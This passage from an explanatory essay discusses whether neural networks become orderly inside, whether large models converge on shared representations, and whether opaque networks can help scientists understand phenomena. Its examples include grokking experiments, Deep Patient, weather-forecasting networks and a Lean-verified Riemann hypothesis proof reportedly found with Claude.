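| One unit, all problems | 48,000 (7 of 8 runs) | only 1 of 8 runs succeeded |
| A layer's units, one problem | 31,000 | 66,000 |

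Ordinary training with weight decay needed about 12 times as many steps as the best version, and ordinary training without it needed about 114 times as many. The second figure is larger partly because training without weight decay is much slower. Comparing the two methods separately is more telling. The best autoencoder without weight decay took 11,000 steps, while weight decay without an autoencoder took 98,000. The researchers tuned each version by trial and error, and each step with an autoencoder takes more computation because the autoencoder also has to run.

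This is stronger evidence than the skulls, because the researchers changed the pressure towards order and measured the effect on learning. But it isn't certain that the order itself helped. Their control was an autoencoder with random weights that never learned anything. When they applied it to a layer's attention weights, together with weight decay, it still cut the median to 33,000 steps, compared with 13,000 for the version that learned. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the cruder effect of forcing the activity to vary in only a few ways. When they applied the random autoencoder to single attention weights, it did harm, and only one run in eight generalised within the 150,000 steps allowed.

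Ordinary training also found the rule eventually, so networks don't need a reward for order to find it. But the task loss alone put little pressure on them to move away from a memorised solution. Sheppard and colleagues call such a loss underspecified, because it scores an orderly network and a disorderly one with the same outputs equally. They have tested the reward for order only on small networks. The version that compresses one component across all problems can't work on a large domain as it stands, because it needs a fixed slot for every possible input.

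### Do large models come to agree?

The optimistic view is that networks become more orderly inside as they are scaled up. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that networks with different designs, data and goals are converging on one shared way of representing the world. The name comes from Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. In this analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and the shared representation would be of the world that produces them.

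They argue that fewer representations are good enough for a thousand tasks than for ten, so models that do more tasks have fewer ways to differ. Larger networks are also more likely to be able to express the best representation, while smaller ones can only approximate it, each in a different way. Kumar and colleagues cite this paper as an example of the optimism they dispute.

To measure agreement between two models, Huh and colleagues listed each picture's nearest neighbours in each model, meaning the pictures that produced the most similar activity. If two lists of ten have three pictures in common, the score for that picture is 0.3. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks also agreed more with one another. The researchers then compared vision models with language models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. The better a language model predicted text, the more its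 neighbours among the captions matched a vision model's neighbours among the images.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that a network's size can inflate such scores. Measures that compare all the distances between examples at once rise with the number of units in a layer, even when the two representations are unrelated. Researchers also commonly compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. This takes 144 comparisons for two 12-layer models and 2,304 for two 48-layer models, so deeper models have more chances to match by luck.

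To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer matched their images, and measured how much agreement remained by chance. After the correction, the trend towards agreement on overall structure largely disappeared. The networks still tended to place the same items near each other, but agreement on the distances between them did not survive the correction.

That correction is disputed. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that the trend can vanish because of how the correction handles the best match over layers, and conclude that convergence on overall structure remains an open question. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare as well as in scale, which makes the contrast hard to interpret. Only the original finding of agreement about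 neighbours has held up.

It is unclear how general this convergence is. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports some convergence among networks that predict the results of actions in five simulated control tasks. Networks with transformer image encoders grew more alike, while one that used ResNet, an older design, remained different. The transformers' shared design may therefore explain some of the convergence.

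*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models align but argues that their representations can't converge to reality, because reality isn't a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) warns that high alignment scores may reflect spurious correlations and recommends studying how models use their representations in tasks.

Huh and colleagues define reality as the joint distribution of the events that generate the data, meaning how often events occur together. This limits what convergence could show about causes because, as with the two coins, models could agree completely on that distribution and still not capture what causes what. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, similarly argues that training on observations puts little or no pressure on a network's internal variables to line up with causes. The argument is theoretical,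 and the paper reports no experiments.

Convergence is also poor evidence that networks are orderly inside. The output layers of the two skull networks match almost perfectly, so a comparison that included those layers and reported the best match would rate the networks as nearly identical. Comparing lists of each picture's neighbours also can't detect duplicated units. If every unit in a layer had an exact copy, all the similarities between pictures would double, so each picture would keep the same neighbours.

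## Can an opaque network help us understand the world?

Scientists who use a network to study something else, such as disease or the weather, may not mind if it is disorderly inside. They want to understand the phenomenon, which is different from understanding the network. Researchers could follow every step of a network that had memorised random labels for a set of pictures and still learn nothing about the things in them. Philosophers disagree about whether a network that predicts a phenomenon well can help us understand it when nobody can follow how the network makes its predictions.

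### Coins on a checkerboard

Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that people can learn about the world from an opaque network. She starts with a much simpler model, which Thomas Schelling devised to study why so many neighbourhoods are racially segregated. Two kinds of coin on a checkerboard represent two groups of people, and empty squares represent vacant houses. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if fewer than 30 percent of its neighbours are of its own kind, so a coin with eight neighbours needs at least three of its own kind to stay. After enough moves the board is segregated, even though the rule allows every coin to stay in a mixed neighbourhood.

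We can learn from this model without following each coin's path, and it doesn't matter whether the model runs on a checkerboard or a computer. Sullivan calls such hidden details implementation black boxes. Even with these details hidden, the model shows how segregation could arise from mild preferences alone. It can't show why real cities are segregated unless there is evidence that real people move for this reason. Sullivan calls the lack of such evidence "link uncertainty", because it concerns the link between the model and the phenomenon. Many years later, researchers found limited evidence for the link, which made the model more informative but no more transparent.

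Sullivan accepts that people could learn little from a system if they knew only its inputs and outputs. She thinks deep networks are not that opaque, because engineers know how they trained the networks, and saliency maps roughly show what the networks respond to. The second reason is weaker than she suggests, since Adebayo and colleagues found that some of these maps hardly change when the network's weights are randomized.

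### Three equally opaque networks

Her main evidence is a comparison of three networks that she considers equally opaque.

Deep Patient, built by researchers at Mount Sinai, learned from the medical records of over 700,000 people. The researchers tested its predictions of 78 conditions on 76,214 patients and reported a 15 percent gain in accuracy. It did surprisingly well on schizophrenia, which doctors find hard to predict, but poorly on uncomplicated diabetes. The researchers suspected that this was because doctors often screen for diabetes at routine check-ups, so the network could infer little about a patient from the fact that they had been tested. Sullivan thinks this suggests that the network partly tracks doctors' decisions instead of the causes of disease. She concludes that Deep Patient shows that records can be used to predict these conditions, but doesn't explain why a patient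 develops one.

In her view, a network that recognises melanoma from photographs is more informative because doctors already have extensive evidence linking a mole's appearance to cancer. The network can help them explain to a patient why a mole needs a biopsy.

The third network predicted people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five pictures each of a gay and a straight person, it correctly distinguished them 91 percent of the time for men and 83 percent for women. Its developers took this as support for a theory that hormones before birth influence both orientation and the shape of the face. But they noted that the network also responded to grooming and to the conventions of dating photographs, which have nothing to do with hormones. Sullivan concludes that the network explains nothing about the origins of sexual orientation.

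The comparison shows that evidence for the link matters, but it can't show that opacity doesn't matter, because opacity was the same in all three cases. Similarly, giving three plants the same amount of water but different amounts of light can't show whether water affects their growth.

### Why the network's workings still matter

Räz and Beisbart, replying to Sullivan, argue that our poor understanding of deep networks does limit what we can explain with them. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?*, Beisbart repeats their objection that Sullivan does not consider "how-actually" explanations, which give the real reason for a phenomenon. Showing that medical records can predict schizophrenia does not explain why anyone develops it.

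The pneumonia records from the 1990s are a good test of the disagreement. A network that predicted a low risk for asthmatics would have matched the records well, but asthmatics had done well because doctors treated them aggressively. A doctor who didn't know that the network relied on asthma would have had no reason to ask how asthmatics were treated.

Sullivan could answer that this is still link uncertainty, since the doctor lacks evidence about why asthmatics survive. But reducing link uncertainty often requires learning more about the network, because people need to know what it relies on before they can tell which link needs evidence. In her own example of the dating photographs, the link to hormones looked weak partly because the developers had worked out that the network was responding to grooming.

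### A forecast without an explanation

According to Beisbart, a scientist who uses a network's prediction to understand why something happened needs an explanation that is at least largely correct, good reason to accept it, and the ability to reason with it. That ability includes reasoning about what would have happened in slightly different circumstances.

One of his examples is a group of 32 networks that Weyn and colleagues trained to forecast the weather over the whole globe. Almost no meteorology went into building them, yet their forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model. Later networks have outperformed conventional models. Beisbart writes such a forecast as an argument:

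1. Temperature, pressure and so on have these values now.
2. The atmosphere changes in the way that the network's function describes.
3. Therefore they will have those values later.

The second premise stands for the entire network. The network may contain a law of nature, a cause or a mechanism, but nobody can tell by looking at it. The argument for a conventional simulation has the same form, with the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe moving fluids, as a premise. Those equations follow from physical laws and also explain how fluids other than air behave. The people who wrote the simulation understood the equations, even if the person running it doesn't.

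A forecaster can have good reason to believe that a successful network contains the right explanation without knowing what that explanation is. Beisbart compares this to trusting that Berta knows where the party is without knowing where it is oneself. The belief may well be true, but it doesn't give the forecaster the explanation. Lemos and colleagues did find an explanation inside a network when they recovered Newton's law of gravitation. Beisbart calls that case "explanation in, explanation out", because they had built in two of Newton's other laws.

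Scientists can learn more by running a model several times with different inputs. Beisbart describes work by Knüsel and Baumberger, who trained a model on the Earth's surface temperature and on the factors that change how much energy enters the atmosphere. Their model combined many decision trees, but a deep network could be used in the same way. The model reproduced the observed warming only when the human contribution was included. If the model is accurate, this suggests that human activity caused at least some of the warming. The researchers didn't need to look inside the model to learn this.

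This supports Sullivan, but the test can't establish a cause without other evidence. Raising the height entered into a vocabulary predictor also changes its output, although height has no effect on vocabulary. To infer a cause, scientists must already have reason to think that the data cover the other relevant causes. Physics gives them such evidence for the climate, but they lack it for many of the conditions that Deep Patient predicts. Even when the test works, it identifies one cause but not the law or mechanism that connects it to its effect.

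### How it learned and what it learned

Beisbart also discusses an argument by Boge, who distinguishes two ways a network can be opaque. People may not know how it learned, meaning how training shaped its calculation, or what it learned, meaning which features of the data it relies on. Boge considers the second kind more serious for science.

In particle physics, for example, suppose a network sorts records of collisions into those that produced a certain particle and those that didn't. Physicists suspect that it computes the particle's mass from the tracks in the detector. They can reweight the records so that mass no longer distinguishes the two groups, then train the network again. If it now does no better than guessing, they know it had been relying on mass, even if they don't know how it computed the mass.

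The physicists could run this check only because they already had the concept of the particle's mass. If a network picked out unusual collisions using a quantity no physicist had thought of, they would not know what to remove. They might discover a new kind of event and be unable to explain it. This is a stronger case against Sullivan than the medical ones, because the missing concept would be one that nobody has yet.

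According to Beisbart, Boge also claims that a network's internal variables and weights have no content about the system it models. Beisbart thinks this goes too far, because they may contain explanatory information that nobody has identified. The addition network supports his view, since Nanda and colleagues worked out what its activity stood for, although they too already had the concepts they found.

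### Finding first and justifying later

Scientists may not need to understand how a network works if they use it only to decide what to investigate. Duede argues that an opaque model can lead to a discovery that researchers then justify by other means. Beisbart considers it uncontroversial that networks are useful for discovery, and his doubts concern only justification.

Astronomers, for example, use networks to search recordings of the sky for pulsars, dead stars that emit regular pulses of radio waves. A network picks out promising signals, and astronomers observe those parts of the sky again. If they find the pulses, the pulsar is real, however the network found it. Otherwise, they have lost some telescope time. A hospital that sends a patient home because a network predicted low risk has no such check.

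The defence works well for the signals that the network selects, but it is weaker for those it rejects, because nobody observes them again. If the network systematically misses an unusual kind of pulsar, confirming the pulsars it does find will never reveal the mistake. Confirming a pulsar also does not explain its pulses. Astronomers explain them with a theory of rotating stars that does not depend on the network.

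### Many facts from few patterns

Critics also complain that networks contain no theory. Andrews replied that people need theory to build networks, but this leaves open whether a trained network contains any. The philosopher Philip Kitcher's account of explanation can make the question precise. He held that science explains by using the same few patterns of reasoning to derive many facts. On this "unificationist" view, Newton's laws explain so much because the same short derivations cover planets, tides and cannonballs.

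Prasetya, in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, uses this view against Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, who argued that people can explain neural networks however complex they are. They examined four other accounts of explanation and found that none rules out complexity. Prasetya objects that every trained network needs its own enormous derivation. The millions of numbers that lead one network to the label "cat" don't help derive what another network will do. Erasmus and Brunet answer that this confuses explaining with unifying as much as possible, since a derivation can unify less than Newton's mechanics does and still explain something.

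That dispute concerns explanations of networks, but *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* applies it to what networks learn about the world and finds some truth on both sides. The paper borrows a distinction from Ioannis Votsis, who calls a hypothesis "monstrous" if evidence for one part gives no support to the others. "Mars has two moons and lead melts at 327 degrees" is monstrous. So is the solution of a network that has memorised its sums, because a right answer to 3 + 5 is no reason to trust its answer to 40 + 61. After grokking, the same few frequencies produce all the answers, so success on some pairs is evidence about the rest.

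According to the paper's "fractured understanding hypothesis", most networks end up between these extremes, with many rules that each capture a real regularity but do not form a unified theory. The paper gives three reasons. A flexible network can express a vast number of patchwork solutions. Gradient descent improves the network in small steps, so it can easily reach a patchwork first. Once the patchwork predicts well, replacing it would barely reduce the loss. Several groups have seen networks find the rule without weight decay, so the paper overstates its case when it claims that a network would otherwise go on memorising indefinitely.

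On this account, compression isn't enough for understanding, because a shortcut also compresses the data, into a rule as short as "grass means cow." The rule also has to stay reliable when irrelevant things change, such as the background of a photograph. The paper deliberately sets causes aside, however, so a network could meet its standard while having no information about what would happen if somebody intervened. The standard also concerns what the network understands, while Beisbart asks what people understand by using it. A network could therefore meet the standard without helping Beisbart's forecaster understand anything more.

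Beisbart suggests that if a network predicted correctly over an extremely broad range of cases, it would be hard to believe that it contained no laws or causes, and its breadth would itself be a kind of unification. He thought the networks of 2025 were too narrow for this argument. It seems more plausible for today's language models, which handle subjects from medicine to number theory. But Nikankin and colleagues found that language models do arithmetic with a patchwork of rules, which suggests that one model can answer many kinds of question by many separate methods. Broad success is therefore good evidence that a model has learned a great deal, but weaker evidence that it has organised what it learned.

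### Theory inside a network and theory on the page

Language models can also write theories down, which the networks in most of this debate could not do. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He had found it with the company's model, Claude, the newsletter Understanding AI reported that month in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the communities behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

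This is the clearest case of Duede's argument. Claude's internals are as opaque as those of any large model, but the proof consists of explicit steps from stated assumptions, so its validity doesn't depend on those internals or on who produced it. Systems built on deep networks can therefore produce theory, not only correlations.

We can learn very little from the proof about how the theory is organised inside the model. A second version has only 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it by computer too, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The shorter text is no evidence that Claude's internal activity became more economical. A model that does arithmetic with many overlapping rules could still write a short and general proof about arithmetic. Conversely, the addition network had an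 elegant method inside it but could output only a number, so people had to write the method down.

A written theory has a great advantage for people who want to understand something, because they can read it, test it and reason with it, as Beisbart requires, without having to look inside the network. A reader can know from a Lean certificate that a theorem is true without grasping why, so the certificate alone is not enough.

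Outside mathematics, no program can certify that a theory is true. If a language model proposed a new account of schizophrenia, researchers would still need trials and measurements to test whether it held for real patients. Link uncertainty would remain even if the theory were clear.

### What could a system have derived in 1911?

A model that writes out Newton's laws may only be repeating a textbook. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, has proposed a test that avoids this problem, as the Free Press Journal reported in October 2026. Developers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915.

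*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* includes a similar but much smaller experiment, based on its story of Kepler's emperor. The networks trained on 12 of Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars opposite the Sun and 10 further sightings. The version that only fitted curves to the recorded positions learned the planet's periodic motion, but its output did not give an orbit in space.

A second version fitted the size, shape and timing of an orbit, and fixed rules then used these to calculate the planet's position in the sky. It estimated a period of 687.05 days and an eccentricity of 0.096, where 0 is a circle. The modern values are about 687 days and 0.093. That is impressive accuracy from so few observations, but the network only had to find the numbers, because the person who built it had already included Kepler's laws that planets follow ellipses around the Sun and sweep out equal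 areas in equal times. The paper replies that Kepler also worked from geometrical assumptions and did not search through every possible curve.

Hassabis's test raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. A system trained on the knowledge of 1911 could fairly use special relativity, which Einstein had published in 1905. But its developers already know the answer, and they could give part of it away through their choice of design, training data or prompts.

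The test also needs a standard that curve-fitting can't meet. Astronomers in 1911 knew that Mercury's elliptical orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's law predicts. A system could match those observations by turning the ellipse a little more each century, without any new theory of gravity. The bending of starlight by the Sun would be a better test, because nobody had yet measured it. In 1911 Einstein calculated a shift of 0.83 seconds of arc. His finished theory gave about twice as much, and measurements during the 1919 eclipse were closer to the larger figure. If a system wrote down equations that gave the larger figure, people could check them against those measurements without looking inside the system.
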